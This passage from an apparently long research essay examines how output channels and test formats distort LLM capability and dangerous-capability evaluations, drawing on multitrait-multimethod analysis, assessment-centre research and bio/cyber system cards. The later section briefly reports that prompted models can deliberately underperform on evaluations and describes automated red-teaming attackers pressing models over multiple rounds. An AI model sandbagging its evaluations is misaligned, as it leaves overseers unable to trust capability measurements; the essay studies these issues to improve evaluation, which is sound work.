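The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than one would expect from random data. These are its heaviest weights.

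| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
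| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The component could reflect a channel, a skill or a developer's priorities.

The channel explanation is poorly supported, although the four positive benchmarks all have the model act step by step in an environment instead of giving one answer. SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, normally works that way too, but it isn't on the list, so its weight can't be larger than 0.26 in either direction. A general advantage with tools should have shown up there. An effect limited to desktop control would fit OSWorld and OSUniverse but not the factory game. The smaller data set of 19 models doesn't support the channel explanation either. Its second component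 grouped HumanEval, which models answer in code, with GSM8K, which they answer with a number, and contrasted both with harder tests of science and mathematics.

A skill, such as keeping track of a long task, fits the four benchmarks better. But nobody gave the models the same office work as a written exercise, or the same mathematics as a sequence of actions, so we can't separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the output channel.

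Epoch AI favours developer priorities as the explanation, and takes the component as slight evidence for the contingent world. It argues that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and so got models that were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models at the two ends of the component do suggest a difference between developers, and release date doesn't explain it, because both ends mix older and newer models. But if coding had been the priority, SWE-bench Verified should have had a heavy weight, and it did not. Developer priorities also would explain why one company's models differ from another's, but not whether they differ in skill or in familiarity with a channel, since a company can train either.

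The missing data are another reason for caution. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models, one model's good result could have raised the estimated scores of the others. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis without Claude models. If agentic tasks still separated from mathematics and vision, the component would not be specific to one company's models.

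### Has anyone built the matrix for language models?

Several researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to language models, mostly to study something other than capabilities. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires on the same five traits. A trait passed if its correlation across the two questionnaires exceeded its correlations with other traits by an average of more than 0.40. This comparison produces a real multitrait-multimethod matrix, but two questionnaires are very similar methods, and high agreement between them is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

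Contreras tested this by giving 25 models a questionnaire about habits particular to language models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers formed five very reliable scales. The same models then wrote 2,500 open-ended replies to everyday requests. Three language models rated every reply on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations below are all validities in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

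| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and automated judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports predicted almost none of that behavior. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough for self-report to correlate with them at up to 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. For responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with the judges than with people, which suggests that checking one automated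 measure against another may be misleading. However, that difference only just reached significance and was one of many possible comparisons.

The study changes the output channel from a number in JSON to open text, but it also changes the task from describing a habit to showing it, so the gap can't be attributed to the channel. A side result points to a different method effect. Contreras wrote some items as statements to agree with and others as short scenarios with four possible responses. Both kinds required a single number in JSON, yet scores from the two kinds on the same intended trait correlated at −0.07 on average. The wording of a question can evidently change how models rank even when the output channel stays the same.

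*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has the most ambitious framework but no data. It proposes representing each answer as a point in a mathematical space and measuring a model's instability by how far its answers move when the prompt changes. Its methods are ways of varying the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning the model a persona. The distances are meaningful only if small changes in the text produce small movements in the space. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a program violates this condition, because it barely alters the text but completely changes what the program does. The paper therefore excludes formal logic, arithmetic and executable code, which rules out most of the comparisons between prose and code. The framework also treats instability across prompts as a trait, although Campbell and Fiske would have called it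 a method effect.

Desai and colleagues come closest to a matrix of capabilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Rankings from capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as well as rankings from benchmarks for the same concept. But safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, produced rankings more like those from the reasoning benchmarks than those from other tests of bias.

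Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks by format, for instance multiple choice against free responses graded by a language model. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. This is the best evidence so far that method variance affects capability and safety rankings in general. But existing benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their format, and Desai and colleagues say that these benchmarks don't form a fully crossed design. They also left out every task that takes more than one turn, which excludes most tool use.

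None of these studies measures several capabilities in each of several output channels. The small matrix built from Kate and colleagues' scores comes closest, but it has no reliability estimates.

### What a network of predictions would add

Even a complete matrix would contain only correlations. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that these mean little until researchers have said which ones they expect. A nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, is a set of stated relations between abilities and tests. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to the other abilities and tests in the network.

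Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before they write any questions. They would state which narrow tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In the paper's example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. The researchers would then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the tasks into a reasoning score, and test whether the correlations match the predictions. If they don't, the researchers must change either the benchmarks or the network. The data don't determine which, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

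The alternative Freiesleben answers most carefully comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to mechanisms inside them. Borsboom also objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so finding the predicted ones is at least a necessary condition. This is true but a weak defence, because the planning and translation scores would satisfy any network that predicted a close link between those skills, even though the link would be an accident of release dates.

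The time trend also makes it harder to test predictions that two abilities are independent. All twelve of Zhu's benchmarks correlated positively with one another, so a network that includes such a prediction will tend to fail on raw scores even if it is correct. Researchers would need to state their predictions for models of similar date and size.

Researchers also disagree about where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll, a leading theory of human abilities, because people will read a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Kearns considers it misguided to import such theories whole because language models, unlike people, may be trained on data that contains the test, and they improve predictably with size. The limited evidence favours Kearns. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll to their 591 models but could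 not get an acceptable match. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may differ from the human one.

A network can also include predictions about unseen results, and these can conflict with the correlations. Four of Zhu's benchmarks stand in for paid work. After the adjustment for date, they formed no separate factor, which suggests that they measure nothing distinct. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out work benchmark better than one general factor did. The improvement was small, about 4 per cent of the variance in scores, and it reversed with a different type of prediction software. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the information that a single score misses isn't specific to paid work.

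For output channels, the most informative predictions would be about how scores change in experiments. If a mathematics score reflects mathematical ability, it should hardly change when the same model answers the same problems in JSON, provided it has room to work through them, and it should fall when the problems get harder. A correlation between JSON and free-text scores across models tests neither prediction, because it stays the same if every model's score drops by the same amount.

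## Is a difference between channels error or part of the capability?

In the MathConstraint study, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 42.6 per cent of the puzzles unaided and 77.5 per cent when it could run Python. Part of that gain is an improvement that most models shared. In a multitrait-multimethod analysis, the rest would count as method variance, which psychologists usually measure in order to remove it. Someone who needs puzzles solved might instead count it as part of the model's capability, since Opus did solve more of them with Python.

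The objection is also partly conceptual, because turning a puzzle's rules into a program that can search for a solution is itself an ability, and Python doesn't supply it. Opus would presumably have the same advantage on a new set of puzzles. There is also no neutral channel that gives the true score. Prose is a channel too, and an average over prose, JSON and code doesn't match any situation in which people use the model. On this view, method variance is information about what a model can do and in which channels, and an evaluator who subtracts it may discard the most useful part of the result.

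Personnel psychologists have argued over the same problem since the 1980s, with job candidates in place of models.

### Assessment centres

An assessment centre is a hiring or promotion procedure in which trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises, such as a group discussion or a role play, and rate them on qualities such as leadership or planning. In *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, Dewberry (2024) traces the method to the selection of German officers in the 1930s and American spies in the Second World War. In one exercise, would-be spies had to build a small structure while stooges undermined and criticised them. The American programme scored candidates on a grid of qualities and situations, and modern centres do much the same.

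That grid is a multitrait-multimethod design if the qualities are the traits and the exercises are the methods. In 1982 Paul Sackett and George Dreher ran a factor analysis on such ratings and found factors that matched the exercises instead of the qualities. Putka and Hoffman (2013), in *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects*, give typical figures from three rounds of a promotion centre with 633 candidates. In the first round, ratings of the same quality in different exercises correlated at 0.25. Ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.22 across exercises and 0.60 within the same exercise. These results are poor by Campbell and Fiske's criteria, because ratings of the same quality across exercises correlated only slightly more than ratings of different qualities across exercises, and far less than ratings of different qualities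 within an exercise.

Psychologists first thought this was a fault in the method. Assessors might have formed one impression per exercise and rated every quality to match, a halo effect like the one Thorndike described in 1920. Designers gave assessors less to keep track of and trained them to a common standard, but the exercise effect persisted.

Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, argued that candidates really do perform differently in different exercises, and that assessors record this fairly accurately. Lance concluded that centres should assess how well people do particular tasks or roles, and stop trying to measure general qualities.

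A 2002 experiment by Filip Lievens supports the claim about accuracy. Lievens controlled how the candidates performed, and the ratings matched their performance both when it was steady across exercises but differed between qualities and when it varied by exercise but hardly at all by quality. In Putka and Hoffman's data, a different pair of assessors watched each exercise, and a single assessor's rating had a reliability of about 0.77. So the exercise effect is not one assessor's private impression, although two assessors could share a mistaken one.

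Neither result shows that the differences between exercises matter for the job. A candidate might do badly in a role play because they dislike acting. Overall scores from assessment centres do predict job performance, but the part of a candidate's score that is consistent across exercises could alone explain this.

### Estimates and replies

Estimates of the exercise effect depend on the statistical model, as estimates of method variance usually do. Lievens and James Conway reviewed 34 matrices in 2001 and found that qualities and exercises accounted for equal shares of variance. *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components* (Lance, Lambert and colleagues, 2004), a reanalysis that both of them joined, found that exercises mattered far more. Bowler and Woehr's 2006 review produced estimates that fell between those two results. Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues note the disagreement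 among the three in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*.

| Analysis | Qualities | Exercises | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lievens and Conway | 34% | 34% | Not separated |
| Lance and colleagues | Not separated | 52% | 14% |
| Bowler and Woehr | 22% | 33% | Not separated |
| Putka and Hoffman | 0.4–1.4% | 33–40% | 15–19% |

The 2001 review used correlated uniqueness, which can overstate trait variance when methods are related. The exercises were related, since performance in different ones correlated at about 0.42. On the 20 matrices that Lance and colleagues could compare directly, a general factor accounted for 27 per cent of the variance under correlated uniqueness and 14 per cent under their preferred model. They acknowledged that they could not tell which model was true. Their preferred model also had no separate factors for skills such as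 leadership and planning, because models that included them produced proper solutions for only two data sets.

Putka and Hoffman found that qualities that held steady across exercises explained almost none of the variance, but 22 to 24 per cent was specific to a combination of quality and exercise. They take this to mean that qualities are real but depend on the situation: influencing a group may require good arguments, while influencing one subordinate may require offering a reward. GPT-4o's answers about tool data followed a similar pattern, with code helping it count entries but hurting when it looked up a single value. Dewberry suspects that the effect arises because not every quality was rated in every exercise. That seems doubtful, since doing well in an exercise should raise all the ratings in it, and the analysis has a separate term for that.

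Ten commentaries followed Lance's article in 2008, and nearly all disagreed with it. Some said that the centres were badly run, rated each quality on too few items or had chosen the wrong qualities. Dewberry replies with four studies of well-run centres, three of them published after the debate. In all four, stable qualities accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance. This answers most of the commentators, but one objection remains. Employers want to know how someone will do in situations that the centre did not include, and a score for one role play gives them little information about that. Dewberry concedes that task-based centres don't offer this kind of generalisation.

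Researchers still disagree about whether assessment centers should measure qualities. *Assessment centers* (Jackson, Blair and Ingold, 2024) introduces a journal issue in which Dewberry calls for an end to measuring them and another article proposes a new one, inclusive leadership.

### Competence and performance

Even if Lance is right, real variation in performance may not reflect variation in the ability a test is supposed to measure. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying general ability the test is meant to reveal. Someone without the competence can perform well by spotting a pattern in the answers, and someone with it can perform badly because the print is too small.

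Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found gaps in both directions. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Three models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit for each colour, and worked with or without Python. They always had to answer in JSON, giving the rule in words and the finished grid in digits. Comparing text with images therefore changes the input but not the answer format, while adding Python changes how a model can work out its answer.

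| Model | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

These are percentages of correct grids. People, who saw only images, got 73 per cent right. Python helped o3 a lot with images, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid, but Python did not help any model with text.

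The models' ranking depends partly on formatting. The scorer rejected correct grids if a model added brackets or separated the rows with commas or slashes. When Beger and colleagues accepted such grids, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 while Gemini's stayed at 66.0, which moved Claude from third place to second.

The researchers also judged whether each rule expressed the intended idea, fitted the examples through an unintended pattern, or was wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by the arbitrary digits that labelled them, and returned the second smallest. Its answer was correct. The next table compares the percentage of all puzzles with correct grids to the percentage with intended rules, when models had Python. The figures for rules in text are calculated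 from the study's published breakdown.

| Model | Text, correct grid | Text, intended rule | Images, correct grid | Images, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

Accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule with text, and understates it for all three models with images. When o3 switched from text to images, its accuracy fell 46 points but its rate of intended rules fell only 17, so most of the drop came from something other than failing to find the rule. Nearly half of o3's image attempts contained a visual error, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. The ranking also depends on the measure, since with text Claude is 21 points behind o3 in accuracy but level with it on intended rules.

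The rule a model writes may not show how it produced its grid. The rules matched the grids in over 90 per cent of cases, but a model could have reached a grid another way and then written a rule to describe it. The rules also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 of the text puzzles three times without Python, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles.

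The comparison with people is even weaker. When o3 was given the puzzles as text, 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, against 7 per cent of people's correct answers. But the researchers couldn't classify 19 per cent of the human rules, and leaving those out raises the human figure to 9 per cent. People also never saw the digits that led the models to take shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

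### Three targets for a claim

An unintended rule that produces the right grid is a failure if the claim is about humanlike abstraction, but not if it is about solving puzzles. In the same way, generalizability theory counts differences between exercises as error only if a rating is meant to generalise to other exercises. Putka and Hoffman show how much this choice affects the numbers. These are the reliabilities of a single assessor's rating of one quality in one exercise:

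| What the rating should generalise to | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Another assessor, same exercise | 0.77 |
| Another exercise, same assessor | 0.27 |
| Another exercise and another assessor | 0.18 |

A claim about a language model can have at least three targets:

- **The model without tools.** The claim is about what the model can work out by itself, in whatever notation it writes the answer.
- **The model in a given harness.** The claim is about how the model does with particular tools, formats and instructions, usually those of a product.
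- **The best performance obtainable in any channel.** The claim is about what someone could get out of the model by choosing the channel well.

The effect of Python in the MathConstraint study is error for some of these targets and signal for others. With Python, Opus gained 35 points on the main set of puzzles, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 11 points on an easier set.

| Effect of Python | Model without tools | Model in a harness with Python | Best in any channel |
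|---|---|---|---|
| Opus gains 35 points | Error | Signal | Signal |
| DeepSeek loses 11 points | Error | Signal | Error |

Using the Python scores to estimate unaided ability would overestimate Opus by 35 points and underestimate DeepSeek by 11. For a company whose product runs Python, the same scores measure how well the models do the job. For the third target, Opus's gain counts because someone could obtain it, but DeepSeek's Python score should be set aside because the model does better without Python.

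The objection is right about the second and third targets but wrong about the first. The claim that Opus can solve 77.5 per cent of these puzzles unaided is false, however useful the programs are. Performance without tools is still not the same as competence. Without Python, o3 completed 77 per cent of the ConceptARC text puzzles but gave the intended rule for only about 55 per cent.

The precedent from assessment centres also has a limit. Their exercises imitate parts of a job, so a difference between exercises plausibly matters at work, but a strict answer format may not imitate any part of a real task. Claude lost 12 points on ConceptARC because of brackets and separators. That loss is error for all three targets unless the software in a real product would reject the same grids.

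The third target is the hardest to measure. Nobody can try every channel, so the best score found may be well below what is possible. The best channel can also differ from one ability to another, as it did for GPT-4o. Random error can also make the result too high, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability. If a model were equally good in five channels and the scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five would overstate its ability by about 3.5 points on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the channel on one set of problems and reporting the score on another.

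## What do dangerous-capability tests miss when they use one channel?

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. A test that uses one channel can miss help the model would give through another, and a low score doesn't show whether the model struggled with the subject or with the form of the test. Developers now test biology through several channels, and the results disagree often enough that the choice of channel can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold.

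### The channels in use

WMDP, released in 2024 and now mostly of historical interest, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testing all three subjects through one channel made them easier to compare than they are now, but picking one answer from four is weak evidence that a model could help someone through a long project. By August 2025, the best models also scored near the maximum on many benchmarks, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Evaluators have since added harder questions, long tasks with tools, and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help.

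Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers most of these channels. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel one. Most of the tests have a score above which Anthropic considers the result notable.

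| Channel | Test | Weapons | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with images | Virology Capabilities Test | Known | 0.58 | 0.221 (experts' average) |
| Long tasks with tools | Two virology planning tasks | Known | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Automated design task | DNA synthesis screening | Known | 1 of 10 cases | 10 of 10 |
| Writing and running code | Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Novel | Above the mark | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people |
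| Conversation with experts | Biology red teaming | Both | Median rating of 2 out of 4 | 2 for known weapons; 4 from a third of experts for novel ones |

(Red teaming means probing a model for dangerous behaviour. The marks for expert ratings come from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April.)

The cybersecurity tests use a narrower range of channels. The four capability tests in the September card, including Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, all involve finding or exploiting software flaws.

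### One model, several results

The virology questions, the long tasks and the experts all give consistent evidence about known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold for them. The DNA test is the exception, but Anthropic doubts its scoring and plans to drop the test.

The channels gave different results for novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 cleared the first mark on the coding test, but no expert gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model is below the threshold because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only specialists would catch. Anthropic describes the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient", which seems reasonable because designing a sequence is a small part of developing a weapon.

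But these tests differed in more than their channel. The coding test used the final model, while the experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The panel was also small. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning no better than a textbook or a simple web search. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it.

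The April card contains a cleaner comparison, because people and the model worked on the same task. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a long virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Twelve people working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures. In five further runs, the model worked alone as an agent with more tools and averaged 4.0. The two results are close, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only five runs.

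Neither result met Anthropic's threshold of fewer than 1.8 failures, but Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, above the threshold for those. The agent had tools in both cases, so the opposite outcomes probably come from the tasks and where Anthropic set the thresholds.

A change of software within one channel can also reorder models. Anthropic recently updated the way it runs the Virology Capabilities Test.

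| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic is probably right that these differences aren't meaningful, but a gap of three or four points between channels would be no more meaningful.

Cyber results vary widely even when every test involves code. According to *Overview*, a summary of the April card, Mythos Preview solved all the hacking challenges in Cybench. It scored 0.83 on CyberGym, up from 0.67. On the Firefox exploitation test it succeeded 84 per cent of the time, against 15.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who relied only on CyberGym would have seen steady progress and missed the 69-point jump on the Firefox test.

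### When a person stands between the model and the result

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), models answered biology questions alone, and novices answered the same questions with and without models. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored higher than experts working without models (0.492 versus 0.325), but novices using the models scored lower than the experts (0.253).

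The gap varied by test. On a test about human pathogens, assisted novices and models alone scored almost the same (0.413 and 0.411). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The novices had advantages there because they could search the web and work for a long time, and a few found the questions online. The models answered in a multiple-choice format without worked examples.

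Overall, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Trials in a real laboratory have found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of lab work with either the internet alone or the internet and models. Only four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed the core sequence of tasks.

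The trial had so few successes that its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was only about 36 per cent, so its result is not evidence that models are unhelpful. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that interval is below the gain on written tests, which was more than threefold.

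The models in the two studies came from the same few months, so a difference in model strength is unlikely to explain the gap. But the participants and tasks differed, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift on written benchmarks with uplift in laboratory work. In a lab trial, a person carries out the model's advice, as a computer runs a model's program, so the score depends on both the person and the model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does.

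Small trials are even harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 on a written planning task. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was a large outlier. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but a sample that small can't show that there is no effect.

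### Subject tied to channel

Biology and cybersecurity results are also hard to compare when the tests use different formats. Suppose a model scores 80 on a set of biology questions and 50 on long hacking tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). The gap could reflect greater ability in biology, the difference in test format, or both.

| Test | Observed | If only subject matters | If only channel matters |
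|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, questions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cyber, long tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Biology, long tasks | Not tested | 80 | 50 |
| Cyber, questions | Not tested | 50 | 80 |

In the first account, the model is more dangerous in biology. In the second, it is equally capable in both subjects but worse at long tasks. The existing results are confounded, so only the two missing tests could distinguish these accounts. Adding more questions to the existing tests would not help.

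Some proposals would build the confounding into forecasts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests using scores on cheaper benchmarks to predict how much new models help people. The benchmarks would be graduate exams and tests of instruction following for biology, and coding tests and exploit challenges for cybersecurity. If the next model improved only at carrying out long tasks, the cybersecurity forecast would probably rise and the biology forecast would not, even if the improvement helped people equally in both fields.

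Confounding also occurs within biology. Zhang and colleagues had ten people without technical backgrounds answer the written questions, while 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding and agentic tasks. On one of the coding tasks, the average score was 0.778 with a model's help and 0.167 without. Nobody can tell whether models helped so much because of the task, the channel or the participants' programming experience.

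Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing each subject area through every output channel. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design but varies the type of task instead of the channel. For each of several kinds of weapon, it measures how much a model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve one. The two measures sometimes diverged for the same kind of weapon.

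### Can one profile combine the channels?

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, bring separate measurements together by running them all on the same models. They tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and gave each a profile with three parts:

- **Knowledge** comes from 3,773 four-choice questions, with an adjustment for difficulty and guessing.
- **Defence** comes from 298 scenarios, in each of which an automated attacker presses the model for five rounds. A language model grades how well it holds out.
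- **Harm** comes from 200 open questions, some of them drawn from WMDP. It has two numbers, the share of questions that the model doesn't answer and the severity of the answers it gives.

Jin and colleagues don't add these up, because the units differ and a high score is dangerous for some parts and reassuring for others. They do combine the two harm numbers:

expected harm = (1 − share withheld) × severity

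The result depends heavily on what counts as withholding. Some services return an empty reply, which suggests that a filter outside the model blocked the model's answer. In the last column, only refusals in words count as withholding, on the assumption that the blocked answers would have been as severe as the others.

| Model | Withheld | Severity | Expected harm | Expected harm without filtering |
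|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Opus 4.8 goes from the least harmful of these three models to the most harmful. The first figure is the relevant one for someone using the service as it stands, while the second comes closer to measuring the model itself.

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation is 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. Jin and colleagues interpret these modest correlations as evidence that the three parts measure distinct things, though none is reliably above zero after correction for multiple comparisons. But each part also uses a different channel (four-choice questions, long dialogues and open answers). All three correlations therefore compare different traits measured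 in different ways, which Campbell and Fiske treat as a baseline. They could be low because the traits differ, because the channels differ, or both.

One pair of measures comes closer to a test of convergent validity. Defence in long dialogues and the share of answers withheld on single questions both reflect refusal, and they correlate at 0.87. But both measures count empty replies as safe, and the share of empty replies in the dialogues correlates with defence at 0.935. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the companies' filters.

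FUSE also has a small cybersecurity trial. The shared protocol makes it easier to compare models within a subject, but it doesn't separate the effect of the subject from that of the channel. All the chemistry and biology tests used text only, while in cybersecurity three of the same models had tools. Those three models' defence scores were 60 to 66 in chemistry and biology and 32 to 61 in cybersecurity. The drop could come from the subject, the tools or the attacker, which adapted to the model's replies over five rounds in chemistry and biology but followed a fixed script of three rounds in cybersecurity. The framework has both a text mode and a tool mode, but Jin and colleagues did not run either subject in both.

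The severity scores also need care, because the language model that assigned them scored a sample of answers 18 points higher on average than three human experts did. Its ranking of those answers was similar to the experts' (a correlation of 0.63), so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models.

### Scores that are too low

Refusals vary by channel and can make a capable model look incapable. Anthropic found that red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for known weapons were prone to this problem, and took several of those scores from the helpful-only version. External safeguards have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that block it from high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable could score low on such tasks simply because the safeguards worked.

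Weak elicitation is harder to detect than refusals, which evaluators can count. On the RNA coding test, Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens, which the outside review prices at $50. People could spend up to two or three hours, and the review puts the pay of comparable specialists at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, although its prices imply 6 to 15 times, excluding the cost of the model's graphics processor. When Anthropic raised the limit to two million tokens, allowed more time and supplied reports on eight earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The reports may have helped more than the larger budget, but the standard test evidently didn't show the model's best performance.

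In trials with people, elicitation depends on the participants. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though much lab work involves judging how things look. Participants with access also struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models for one task. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In Anthropic's protocol trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than an earlier group using Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6), but the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a dip in Opus 4.6's performance may be an artefact of elicitation.

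Models can also underperform deliberately. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) found that when prompts induced models to do this, the size of the effect varied with the type of task and the model.

### The best channel or the average?

A safety threshold should usually be applied to a model's score in its best channel, because someone who wants to misuse the model can choose how to use it. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 70, and a model's true level is 60 in four channels and 76 in a fifth. If the developer used the average, about 63, the model would get no safeguards, and anyone who found the fifth channel would get the dangerous level of help.

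Taking the highest score has the opposite fault when scores are noisy. Suppose another model's true level is 66 in all five channels, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single score will exceed 70 about 9 per cent of the time. The highest of five will exceed it about 38 per cent of the time, so the developer would often restrict a model that is below the threshold in every channel.

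If the developer retests the highest-scoring channel on new problems and acts on the retest alone, the chance of a false alarm for the second model returns to 9 per cent, and the retest would still catch the first model about 98 per cent of the time. A developer might accept more false alarms anyway, since missing a dangerous model could do much more harm than restricting a safe one.

For its automated biology tests in April, Anthropic estimated the ceiling by reporting the highest score from several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. But on the RNA test, it compares the average of eight runs with the human marks. One of Mythos 5.1's eight runs beat the best of the 57 people at prediction, so using the best run would have given a more alarming result.

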